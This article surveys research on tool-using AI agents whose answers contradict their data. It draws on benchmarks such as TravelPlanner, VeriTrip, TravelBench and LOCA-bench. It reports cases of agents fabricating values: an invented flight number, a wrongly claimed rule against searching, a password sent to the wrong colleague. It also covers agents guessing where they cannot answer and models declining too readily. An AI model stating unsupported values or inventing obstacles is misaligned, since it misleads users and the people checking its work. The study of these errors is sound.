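# When Tool-Using AI Agents Contradict Their Own Data: Hallucinated External Information and How It Arises

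## What it means for an agent's answer to disagree with its data

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call outside programs, such as a flight search or a database query, and use the results in its next step. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Without tools it can only write, but with them it can also look things up and act, so agents can plan trips, handle customers' orders and report sensor readings. Tools also make possible a particular kind of error, in which an agent may query a database, receive the correct entry and then state a value that the entry does not contain. Researchers mostly classify this as "hallucination", a term from earlier work on text generation, but they disagree about how well it fits.

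### From the request to the answer

An invented example shows the steps. A small airline keeps a table with two rows.

| Flight | From | To | Date | Departs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XA 214 | Oslo | Rome | 3 May | 09:40 | €118 |
| XA 587 | Rome | Oslo | 7 May | 18:15 | €142 |

Each row is a record (an entry in the system behind a tool) and counts as the truth for the task. A traveller asks the airline's agent for a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May, a return flight on 7 May, and the total price.

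The model receives this request along with the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. It cannot open the table itself, so it writes a call, a short piece of structured text that names the flight search and gives its arguments, here Oslo, Rome and 3 May. Software outside the model reads the call, runs the search and sends back the tool result, which is the text of the row for XA 214. The software adds that text to the context, which is everything the model can read when it writes (instructions, conversation, examples and tool results). A second call, with the cities reversed and the date set to 7 May, returns the row for XA 587. The model then answers that the traveller can fly out on XA 214 at 09:40 and back on XA 587 at 18:15 for €260 in all. If the traveller had asked for a booking, the last step would have been an action, a further call with the two flight numbers among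 its arguments.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) express this loop in formulas in their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The agent has a goal *g* and, at step *t*, a belief state *b*ₜ, which is its current picture of a world it cannot observe directly. From these it forms a plan, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and turns the plan into an action, *a*ₜ = E(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ), typically a tool call. The world moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent gets an observation, *o*ₜ₊₁ = Z(*s*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which it uses to update its beliefs. Because *b*ₜ is an input to Z, what the agent observes depends partly on what it already believed, and not just on what the table holds.

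In the plain design, nothing links the flight number in the answer to a cell in the table. The model generates "XA 587" the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, from a context that mixes several sources. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists user input, the developer's prompt, stored memory and feedback from the environment among the sources. The finished sentence doesn't show which source a value came from.

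A data mismatch is a value in an agent's plan, answer or action that the records or the tool results do not support. A mismatch can arise in at least six places in the flight example.

An agent fabricates when it supplies a value that no tool returned. For example, it may never search for a return flight but still write that the return flight is XA 590 at 17:00. This looks like a real flight, but it isn't in any row of the data.

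An agent may search with the wrong arguments. Suppose its call for the return flight repeats the outbound arguments, Oslo to Rome on 3 May. The tool correctly returns flight XA 214, and the agent offers it as the flight home.

The search may run but return nothing usable. The failure is signalled if the result is an error message, such as a notice that the database is down, and unsignalled if the result is marked as successful but contains an empty list. In both cases, an agent that then names a return flight has fabricated it.

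The other three errors can happen even when both rows are correct in the context. In a mix-up, the agent attaches a real value to the wrong item, and sends the traveller from Oslo to Rome on XA 587. In a copying error, it has the right value but alters, shortens or drops it while rewriting, so that XA 214 becomes XA 241 or 18:15 becomes 8:15. In the third error, the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training, overrides the tool's result. If the training text held many old timetables in which the morning flight to Rome left at 07:30, the agent may give 07:30 although the tool returned 09:40.

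The traveller sees only the final sentence. If it gives XA 587 as the outbound flight, the agent may have mixed up the flights, or it may have searched with the cities and dates reversed. You need the log of calls and results to tell which.

### Why researchers call it hallucination

*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that do not exist, uses "hallucination" in its usual sense of "fluent yet factually unsupported content". Most accounts divide hallucinations by what the content fails to match. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), intrinsic hallucinations directly conflict with the source material the model was given, while extrinsic ones are claims that neither this material nor an outside knowledge base can confirm. Others define "extrinsic" slightly differently, but the basic contrast is between contradicting the context and contradicting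 the outside world.

A data mismatch can contradict either the outside world or the model's context, depending on what the tool has returned. The flight table belongs to the outside world before the search, but any row the tool returns becomes part of the context. If the model invents flight XA 590 without searching, its answer contradicts only the airline's records. Mixing up two retrieved rows contradicts the context itself.

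A category made for agents avoids the difficulty. *Drowzee* (2024), a paper on testing chatbots for factual errors, lists three kinds of hallucination: output that conflicts with the user's input, with the earlier conversation, or with established facts about the world. *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a "knowledge-conflicting" kind, in which an agent's response contradicts the knowledge base plugged into it. It treats errors about world facts as a separate kind, such as a history tutor giving 1783 as the founding year of the United States. The flight table is a knowledge base in this sense, and XA 590 conflicts with it whether or not the agent ever checked the table.

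*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that nobody should call something a hallucination without first stating three things: the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model could see, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. For the traveller's request, the reference world is the two-row table, the visible part is whatever the searches returned, and the rule is that a tool result overrides the model's memory. The 07:30 departure counts as a mismatch only because of that rule. If the table were known to be a year out of date, the departure might not count as one.

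Agents also take actions, and not every bad action comes from misread or fabricated data. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a wrong action as any incorrect or suboptimal behaviour that leads to an unwanted outcome, and a hallucinated action as a wrong action that comes from fabricated or misperceived information about the context. The context consists of the task instructions, the interaction history and current observations, which include tool outputs. An action that is unfaithful to any of these counts as hallucinated.

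In one case from Zhang and colleagues, set in a simulated workplace, an agent takes a wrong action and then a hallucinated one. The agent must message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but it gets the form of the click command wrong and the screen stays on Mike's conversation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this wrong action to poor knowledge of web interfaces. The agent then sends Mark's password to Mike, although its observation still shows Mike's conversation. They class this second action as hallucinated. Each test in the benchmark freezes an agent's situation just before a decision like this one and has a model choose the next action. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, then checks that action against the context.

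The distinction mostly works for the flights. Booking a needlessly expensive fare is merely wrong, while booking XA 587 for 3 May with both rows in the context is hallucinated. The distinction is harder to apply on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues list losing earlier history, when the context window is too small, as a cause of merely wrong actions. But if the row for XA 214 has dropped out of the context and the agent names some other flight, its answer is no better supported than the hallucinated booking.

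Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations much more broadly, as fictitious or erroneous operations, driven by overconfidence, at any of five stages: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. In the flight example, a plan that omits the return leg would be a reasoning hallucination, and a claim to have searched when no search took place would be an execution one. Memorization would cover a stored summary that keeps both flight numbers but omits the dates, and communication would cover a wrong arrival day that one agent passes to another. Lin and colleagues thus count logically flawed plans as hallucinations, while Zhang and colleagues treat flawed planning as an ordinary cause of wrong actions. Because the two schemes differ in substance, rates of "agent hallucination" measured under one are not comparable with rates measured under the other.

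Mix-ups and copying errors don't fit neatly into any of the five stages. Perception is the closest, but Lin and colleagues attribute perception errors mainly to faulty sensors and weak encoding of images and sound. A newer scheme, from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fits better. It treats agent hallucinations as failures of faithfulness to the context and sorts them into planning, tool use and perception. In this scheme, a perception error occurs when the agent plans and calls its tools correctly but then misinterprets, omits or distorts what they return.

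Both schemes also cover calls to tools that do not exist, which are not data mismatches in themselves. If the airline's agent calls a seat-map tool that nobody built, the software returns an error. The traveller has received no false value, and the fault is usually easy to catch because, as Qiu and colleagues note, agent software often screens out obvious execution errors by rule. It becomes a data mismatch only if the agent then reports that seat 14A is free. A call to a real tool with a made-up argument, however, is a data mismatch in an action. A booking call for XA 590, for example, has the right form but contains a value that no record supports.

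### Whether the name fits

One could reasonably object that a mix-up is not a hallucination. XA 587 is a real flight, the agent did retrieve it, and the only fault is that the agent put it in the wrong slot. Nobody would say that a clerk who read across from the wrong line of a timetable was hallucinating. On this view, the word should apply only to invented information. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent workflows, uses it in roughly this way. It defines hallucinated facts as fabrications with no factual basis, and puts clashes between the model's memory, retrieved documents and tool outputs under a separate heading.

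Sorting by cause is also difficult, because the cause often isn't visible. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary shop assistant called Eva. If a customer asks whether a brand of organic tomato sauce is available and Eva answers with apple sauce or shampoo, the paper calls the error hallucination. If Eva says that milk and eggs are in good supply when they have nearly sold out, the paper calls it catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through later training. To the customer, both are just answers that don't match the stock.

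The main reply to the objection is that the output is equally fluent and equally unsupported, whatever error inside the agent produced it, and shows no sign of doubt. The wider use of "hallucination" also has precedent. *Drowzee* counts it as a hallucination when a model switches references between two people in a conversation, which is essentially a mix-up. *TravelPlanner* (2024), a trip-planning benchmark, applies the word to plans that confuse pieces of supplied information, because they no longer match its database.

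Qiu and colleagues planted their three kinds of error in real agent logs and had fourteen language models look for them. The best accuracy on the agent logs was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese, while answering "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%. These results suggest that having a second model read the log is a weak safeguard. Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones, however, so little can be inferred from these figures about any particular agent.

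Calling every mismatch between an agent's answer and its data a "hallucination" is good enough for a person relying on the answer. Someone repairing the agent needs to know what kind of error occurred, because a model that invents flights probably needs a different fix from one that swaps rows. For repair, "data mismatch" is the more useful general term, with "fabrication", "mix-up" and "copying error" as labels for specific kinds.

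### What the guessing argument explains

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known explanation of hallucination, deals with invented information. It argues that both training and grading reward models for guessing rather than admitting they don't know.

The training half is a piece of statistics. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell the two apart, so if it is bad at telling them apart it will also produce errors. The bound is

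err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous and err_iiv is its error rate on the question "is it valid?", over an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, which is typically little after the first phase of training. Facts that follow no pattern are the worst case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A flight number is much like a birthday in this respect: nothing about Rome or 7 May implies 587.

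Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know", but the way models are graded limits how far this goes. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. If the airline's search for a return flight comes back empty and the model picks a number between XA 100 and XA 999, the guess has one chance in 900 of being right. It therefore scores 1/900 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, and the same guess loses almost nine on average.

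*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from tests to human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues keep both halves of the argument in the later *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

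Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the same work, notes that some questions cannot be answered however good the search is, and that a model can abstain from those. If the airline has no flight home on 7 May, the correct reply is that it has none. The argument therefore applies both to an agent that never searched and to one whose search returned nothing.

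This argument applies much less once the answer is in the context. With both rows in view, the model has no missing information to guess, and copying correctly earns full marks under the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. They acknowledge this limit in a similar case. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. They attribute this to a model that is poorly suited to the task, since a sister model that spells the word out step by step gets it right, and they add that search may not help with such errors. A mix-up of two retrieved rows looks more like the miscounted letters than like the invented birthday. Grading can contribute only indirectly, because an agent unsure which row belongs to which leg gains no points by admitting it.

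## TravelPlanner: travel plans checked against a database

*TravelPlanner*, built in 2024 by researchers from three universities and Meta, tests the same kind of lookup as the two-row airline table, but on a large scale. An agent receives a travel request, gathers data from a fixed database and writes a day-by-day plan. A script then checks the plan's flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions against the same database. The benchmark's developers, and a second team later that year, used it to study how plans come to contain values that are not in the database. Both teams tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the errors they describe also appear in tests from 2026.

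### The database and the rule

Every request names a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget. A three-day trip covers one city, a five-day trip two and a seven-day trip three. Easy requests are for one traveller and have no requirements beyond the budget. Medium requests are for larger groups and add one requirement, such as a cuisine or a room that allows pets, and hard requests add three. Of the 1,225 requests, 1,000 form the test set and 180 the validation set. Twenty graduate students wrote valid plans for the requests, so every request can be met.

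Six tools search the database for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. Of its nearly four million records, about 3.8 million are flights from March 2022. The developers altered much of the data so that models could not recall it from training. They computed fares by multiplying the distance by a random factor, and they assigned restaurants and rental homes to cities at random. The database places a restaurant called Bombay Vada Pav in Charlotte, for example. A correct plan therefore has to take at least its meals and lodging from the tools.

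For scoring, the language model GPT-4-Turbo first turns the text of the plan into a structured list, and scripts then test the list against thirteen rules. Five cover the traveller's explicit wishes, and eight cover common sense, for example that no restaurant should appear twice. One of these eight, called Within Sandbox, requires everything in the plan to be in the database, and a plan that breaks it counts as hallucinated. A single invented breakfast is enough to fail a seven-day plan, so the share of plans that pass can be low even when most of the individual values are right.

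### Searching for the data or receiving it

The benchmark has two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent must find the data itself. It alternates between written reasoning and tool calls and saves useful results in a notebook. Once it decides it has enough data, it calls a planner that sees only the request and the notebook. In the sole-planning mode, the model receives all the necessary data as text, for cities that a human annotator has already chosen.

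GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed the Within Sandbox rule on these shares of the test requests:

| Mode | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches for itself | 37.4% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Model receives all the data | 76.4% | 71.5% | 79.3% |

The searching agent sometimes fails to deliver a plan at all. It has at most 30 steps, and the test stops it early after three failed attempts in a row or when it keeps repeating itself. GPT-4-Turbo delivered 93.1% of its plans in this mode and all of them in the other. *TravelPlanner* defines its overall commonsense score as the number of rules passed divided by the number of rules that apply, summed over all plans, but does not specify whether missing plans count. The published numbers indicate that they do. Mistral-7B delivered only 7.0% of its plans and scored 4.8% overall. If missing plans were excluded, that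 score would mean its delivered plans broke nearly every rule, including very easy ones. The correctly weighted average of GPT-4-Turbo's eight separate commonsense rates also matches its overall score of 63.3%, so the Within Sandbox figures follow the same method.

Across all difficulties, the searching agent passed the rule on about 34% of requests, or about 37% of the plans it delivered, so excluding undelivered plans changes little. With all the data supplied, the pass rate was about 76%.

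The number of requirements in a request made little difference in either mode, which suggests that these mismatches have little to do with how demanding the traveller is. The difference between modes is harder to interpret because sole planning supplies the data but also settles the choice of cities and removes all tool use, so the gap reflects all the work of gathering information. Final scores were very low in both modes. GPT-4-Turbo satisfied every rule on 0.6% of requests when it had to search for the data and on 4.4% when the data was supplied.

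### Missing data and mixed-up data

The developers trace many of the searching agent's failures to incomplete information. They compared what GPT-4-Turbo had saved in its notebook with what a complete plan draws on:

| Average entries, saved against reference | 3-day trip | 5-day trip | 7-day trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.7 of 2 | 1.2 of 3 | 0.8 of 4 |
| Driving distances | 0.3 of 2 | 0.6 of 3 | 1.2 of 4 |
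| Restaurants | 0.9 of 1 | 1.5 of 2 | 2.4 of 3 |
| Attractions | 0.9 of 1 | 1.7 of 2 | 2.4 of 3 |
| Accommodation | 0.9 of 1 | 1.6 of 2 | 2.5 of 3 |

The agent fell short mainly on transport. The reference looks up both flights and driving for every leg, which is more than a traveller strictly needs, but the agent didn't average even one transport result per leg. A seven-day trip has four legs, and the notebook held two transport entries on average. The planner left some of the gaps open and filled others with made-up information. The rule against leaving out key information also had a low pass rate in this mode, between 53% and 58%, compared with about 95% when the model had all the data.

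These numbers, which *TravelPlanner* presents as a comparison of tool use, count notebook entries rather than searches. A return flight may be missing from the notebook because the agent never searched for one, searched and found nothing, or found flights but forgot to save them.

One published failure belongs to the last kind. Two people wanted to travel from Syracuse to Georgia between 16 and 20 March 2022. The agent searched for a flight on 20 March 2023, but the database has no flights for that year. It decided that it had exhausted the options and, wrongly, that the rules kept it from looking up a drive, and it went straight to the planner. The plan put the travellers on flight F1234567, which does not exist in the database. The benchmark's planning instructions give a sample flight number in the same format, F0123456.

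This fabrication began with the wrong year in a search argument. More searching would not have helped unless the agent corrected the year. The developers report that wrong dates were a recurring failure, and that agents kept using them even after repeated searches returned nothing.

Missing data can't explain the failures in the sole-planning mode, where about a quarter of GPT-4-Turbo's plans broke the rule even though all the necessary information was in the context. The developers observed that the agent tends to confuse one piece of information with another, for example by giving the same flight number for the outbound and return flights. They suggest that the agent gets lost in the large amount of information, and cite earlier work on how models lose track of material in the middle of a long text. But they give only one example and no count, so it is unclear how many of the failing plans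 contained mix-ups and how many contained invented names. They also didn't vary the amount of information to see whether it mattered.

### Does more context make it worse?

Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues at LG Electronics in Toronto took up that question in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (August 2024). They used only the sole-planning mode, so the right data was always available, and varied what else the model had to read. Their planner was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo.

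They report a hallucination rate. An appendix defines it by whether a plan contains entities that are not in the reference information, which is the data supplied with the request. Like the Within Sandbox rule, it is counted per plan, so a rate of 61% means that 61% of plans contained at least one unsupported hotel, restaurant, flight or other entity. Taken literally, the definition misses some mix-ups, such as one flight number used for both legs of a trip, because the number is in the reference information and only its place in the plan is wrong.

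The first change was to trim the data, which ran to about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per request. GPT-4-Turbo read each request and worked out the traveller's requirements, with nearly perfect accuracy. The team used these to delete rows that broke them. If the traveller wanted Italian or Mediterranean food, every other restaurant went. They also deleted columns that no plan needs, such as telephone numbers and websites. Together the cuts shortened the data by about 60%. The second change was to put worked examples in front of the request, each showing how a human had planned some other trip. Chen and colleagues ran every condition five times and averaged the results. On the 1,000 test requests they were:

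| Reference data | Worked examples | Hallucination rate | Plans passing every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 61.1% | 0.6% |
| Full | 1 | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| Trimmed | 0 | 49.8% | 2.7% |
| Trimmed | 1 | 40.8% | 4.9% |
| Trimmed | 2 | 44.3% | 6.5% |
| Trimmed | 4 | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| Trimmed | 5 | 53.1% | 5.6% |

Trimming the table helped by about 11 points without examples and nearly 19 with one. The reason is less clear, because trimming both shortens the table and removes the restaurants and rooms that would break the traveller's requirements. The planner has less to read, but much of the selection has also been done already. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing the trimmed table with one padded back to its original size with harmless text, and Chen and colleagues did not make that comparison.

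The worked examples are more informative, because they lengthen the context without changing the data. The first one lowered the hallucination rate by nine points. Each further increase in the number of examples raised it, and with five the planner did slightly worse than with none. The pattern was the same on the validation set, where the rate was 41.6% with no example, 35.5% with one and 49.8% with five. If length alone drove the errors, the first example should have raised the rate too. Probably the first example provides most of the benefit, such as showing what a good plan looks like, while the harm grows with each one added.

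Moving from one example to two raised both the hallucination rate and the share of fully correct plans. A developer who tuned the agent on overall success would therefore have chosen the setting with more hallucinations.

Chen and colleagues suggest that extra examples hurt performance by diluting the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weights the parts of its context as it writes each word. In a much longer context, they argue, the weights are spread so thinly that no part stands out, and the model misses the passage it needs. The idea comes from other researchers' work on long texts. Chen and colleagues did not test it here, and could hardly have done so, because OpenAI does not let users inspect GPT-3.5-Turbo's attention weights.

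A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that the planner copies names from the worked examples. Each example contains a finished plan with hotels, restaurants and flight numbers from another trip. Any of these copied into the new plan would count as a hallucination, and five examples give the planner five times as many names to copy as one does. Tracing the unsupported names to their source would distinguish between the two explanations. If they came from the examples, the remedy would be to replace the names there with placeholders, and the length of the context would matter much less.

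These results all come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already dated in 2024. The team cites its budget as the reason for testing only one model. GPT-4-Turbo, given the full data and no examples, had failed the similar Within Sandbox rule on only about 24% of plans, so a stronger model made more difference than any of the changes to the context. Later experiments on context length and distracting material use newer models.

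### Feedback from rules and from models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an agent could repair its plans. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted plans for the 180 validation requests, a second component commented on each draft, and GPT-4-Turbo revised it, for up to four rounds. They compared comments from four sources: the benchmark's own rules, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a generator of random comments in the right format.

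Rule-based comments can point out to the reviser, for instance, that the accommodation on day 3 is not in the database. After one round of these comments, 46.1% of the plans had improved and 1.1% had got worse. The share that passed every rule rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, and reached 13.9% after four rounds. Comments from GPT-4-Turbo improved 34.4% of the plans in the first round but made 25.0% worse. The share of fully correct plans rose to 9.4%, then fell to 6.7% by the end, below its starting level. GPT-3.5-Turbo's comments did no better in the end than random ones. The models missed real faults, reported nonexistent ones, and prompted revisions that spoiled sound plans.

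These pass rates cover all the rules together, so they don't show how many mismatches each kind of feedback removed. Feedback from the rules also had an unfair advantage, because the same rules were used to grade the final plans. This matters less for data mismatches, since the operator of a real booking agent can check whether each plan's hotels are in the database with an ordinary lookup. It is much harder to write a rule that judges whether a route is sensible.

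In a final experiment, the team trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on plans labelled with the results of the rule checks. Its plans then passed every rule on 8.3% of requests, compared with 3.9% after ordinary training on human plans. The labelled set had 14,800 plans and the human set had 45, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement.

### TravelPlanner scores since 2024

Solver-based methods soon solved the benchmark, according to *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In these systems, a language model helps translate the request into formal constraints, and a conventional program searches the data for a plan that meets them. The program does not invent flight numbers because it takes them from a table.

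*TriFlow* (2025) uses a language model for more of the work and does about as well. It runs GPT-4o through separate phases of retrieval, planning and checking, with up to eight rounds of revision. Its plans passed every rule on 91.1% of the validation requests and scored above 95% on each of the eight commonsense rules, including Within Sandbox. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is only slightly newer than GPT-4-Turbo, so most of the improvement must come from the system around the model.

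Systems that have to find both the data and the constraints themselves score lower. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.4% of its system's plans passed every rule, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative. At least 44.4% therefore passed the Within Sandbox rule, compared with about 34% for GPT-4-Turbo. The paper also notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of 2025, could still suggest a restaurant in the wrong city when it planned alone.

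Their system treats a plan as a set of slots, such as transport on day 1 or lunch on day 2. For each slot *x*, the search results define a set *D*ₓ of available values, and a plan σ is admissible only if σ(*x*) ∈ *D*ₓ for every slot. The invented F1234567 is in no set, while a reused outbound flight number is in the set for the first leg but not in the set for the return. A checking agent reads each draft. If the plan is valid, the system outputs it, and if it is invalid, it goes back to the planner with comments. If no valid plan is possible with the available data, another agent works out what is missing and orders a new search, whereas the agent in the Syracuse case went straight to the planner.

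The checker is also a language model, so its success seems to conflict with the finding that model-written feedback was useless. The most likely explanation is that models had become better critics by 2025, though the extra searches may also account for some of the gain.

Rule-based feedback continues to improve plans, within the limits of what the rules cover. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised its plans in response to a fixed scoring formula, and the share passing every rule rose from 20% to 45%. The paper gives the unrevised baseline as 10%, 20% or 25% in different places, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The formula scores budget, timing, geography, variety and the traveller's constraints, but has no separate score for whether a hotel exists in the database. When the revision addressed only the budget, the share of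 commonsense rules passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. Because each revision can introduce an error, a check against the database is most useful after the last one.

### Successors: searching the web and declining requests

High scores on a tidy database do not carry over to messier sources. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the six search tools with a frozen snapshot of the web: 8,210 documents about 15 cities in China and the United States. The team removed advertisements but left in outdated and contradictory reviews. Some requests identify a destination only by a cropped photograph. The team extracted the facts from the same documents into a hidden database, had people check every entry, and compared each plan with it cell by cell. Train numbers and departure times must match exactly, while names may differ slightly. Factual reliability is the percentage of correct cells,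 so it is not comparable with the plan-by-plan rates above.

| Model | Factual reliability, complex requests | Tool calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.9% | 8 |
| o3 | 53.4% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6% | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 14 |

The best of these models got nearly a third of the cells wrong. The errors include visits longer or shorter than officially recommended, which aren't invented facts, but incorrect train numbers, flight numbers and times were also common. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

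Xu and colleagues attribute better accuracy to more searching. Every model they tested searched more and got more cells right on complex requests than on simple ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the most and scored the highest. The differences between models support this only weakly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with less than a quarter of the tool calls, while Qwen3-VL-235B made 29 calls and had one of the lowest scores. How a model uses the documents it finds seems to matter at least as much as how many it fetches.

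When a first search failed, agents often ignored the instruction to search again and filled in the details from the model's memory. In one case, a search returned high-speed trains for the wrong date, and an agent running on Qwen-VL-Max put one in the plan anyway, so every cell describing that train was wrong. In another, GPT-4o-mini had to cite the documents behind its plan, but it labelled them 1, 2 and 3 instead of using the identifiers the tool had returned.

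TravelBench, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, includes requests that cannot be met, which the 2024 benchmark excluded by design. Its 1,100 requests come from users of the Chinese map service Amap, and 100 of them are unsolvable because a tool or some necessary information is missing. For example, one user asks for an alert when a traffic jam clears, but the agent has no tool to send one. The correct response is a set marker that declares the request unsolved. GPT-5.1 gave it in 80% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 51% and GPT-4.1 in 35%. DeepSeek-V3.2 nevertheless had the highest scores of all models on the solvable requests.

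An agent that misses the marker has not necessarily invented anything, since it may have given a partial answer or asked a question. A high score doesn't prove much on its own either. The small model Llama 3.2 3B recognised 90% of the unsolvable requests but scored about 5 out of 100 on the others, so it may decline requests too readily. Still, the results show that being good at planning does not make an agent decline unsolvable requests, which is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

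In TravelBench, an LLM judge scores each solvable request on several scales from 1 to 5. Invented facts lower one of these scores, but the benchmark has no separate rate for data mismatches. A second judge reviewed 1,500 of GPT-5.1's conversations and marked down 50, mostly for hallucinations that the first judge had missed.

The tool results are not all genuine either. Cheng and colleagues stored about 200,000 real replies from the tools, but an agent's call often differs slightly from any stored one, and GPT-4.1 then writes a plausible reply modelled on similar stored ones. This happened for more than half of the calls in the longer conversations. A judge can still check whether an answer agrees with what the tool returned, but no record supports these generated results, so an agent that reports one faithfully may be describing a train that doesn't exist.

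## Long tool histories: does more context produce more mismatches?

Chen and colleagues' experiments with trimmed data and worked examples did not settle whether length itself causes mismatches, and their contexts held only about 10,000 tokens of data. An agent that reads mailboxes and product catalogues can accumulate hundreds of thousands. Several groups have since run controlled experiments with longer contexts, but most counted failed tasks, and an agent can fail a task without misstating any data. The few studies that counted fabrications got conflicting results.

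### The same request in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts fifteen tasks from an older agent benchmark and sets each in environments of seven sizes. In one task, the agent must collect final-exam dates from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program fills the website and mailbox from templates, so it can create a few courses or many, add courses that have no exam, and mix in irrelevant messages. The request to the agent stays the same throughout.

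A script measures an environment's size by making the tool calls needed to read everything relevant and counting the tokens they return. Sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five random versions at each size, for a total of 75 runs per size. The tools are local imitations of real services such as Google Calendar, the database service BigQuery and the online-shop software WooCommerce. At the end of each run, another script compares the files and databases with their correct final state and scores the run 1 or 0.

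Seven models, all from 2025, worked through the tasks in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. They completed these percentages:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
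| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

The decline is steep for every model, but it is unclear how much of it comes from context length itself. The request stays the same, but more courses mean more rows to find and copy, and a single wrong row fails the run. An agent that gets each row right 99% of the time would complete a ten-row spreadsheet in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰) and a hundred-row one in about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Scores could therefore fall sharply even if the error rate per value did not rise.

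In the largest environments, some data was also lost from the models' context. DeepSeek-V3.2 can hold 130,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 can hold 200,000, and when the history exceeded the limit, the software kept only the most recent part. Claude fetched the lost data again, and at the largest size it received about 1.5 million tokens of tool results per task, six times the size of the environment. Other models seem to have read too little. GLM-4.7 received about 115,000 tokens of tool results in the 128,000-token environments, but only 73,000 in environments twice as large.

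### A sensor reading and a product catalogue

Zeng and colleagues also read the agents' logs and published examples of four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short contexts. One example is a data mismatch. The agent had to check a BigQuery table of factory sensor data and report every reading between 11:30 and 12:30 on 19 August 2025 that fell outside its normal range. The query correctly returned a vibration reading of 1.61 for machine M006 at 12:30, which is within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. The agent then wrote a Python program to do the comparison, but it typed the sensor data into the program instead of loading it from the query result, and it entered the reading as 2.46. As a result, the program flagged M006, and the anomaly report wrongly included it.

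This looks like a copying error, though it would be a mix-up if 2.46 was another sensor's reading. Zeng and colleagues do not trace where the number came from. Either way, the comparison was sound, so checking the program's logic would not have revealed the mistake.

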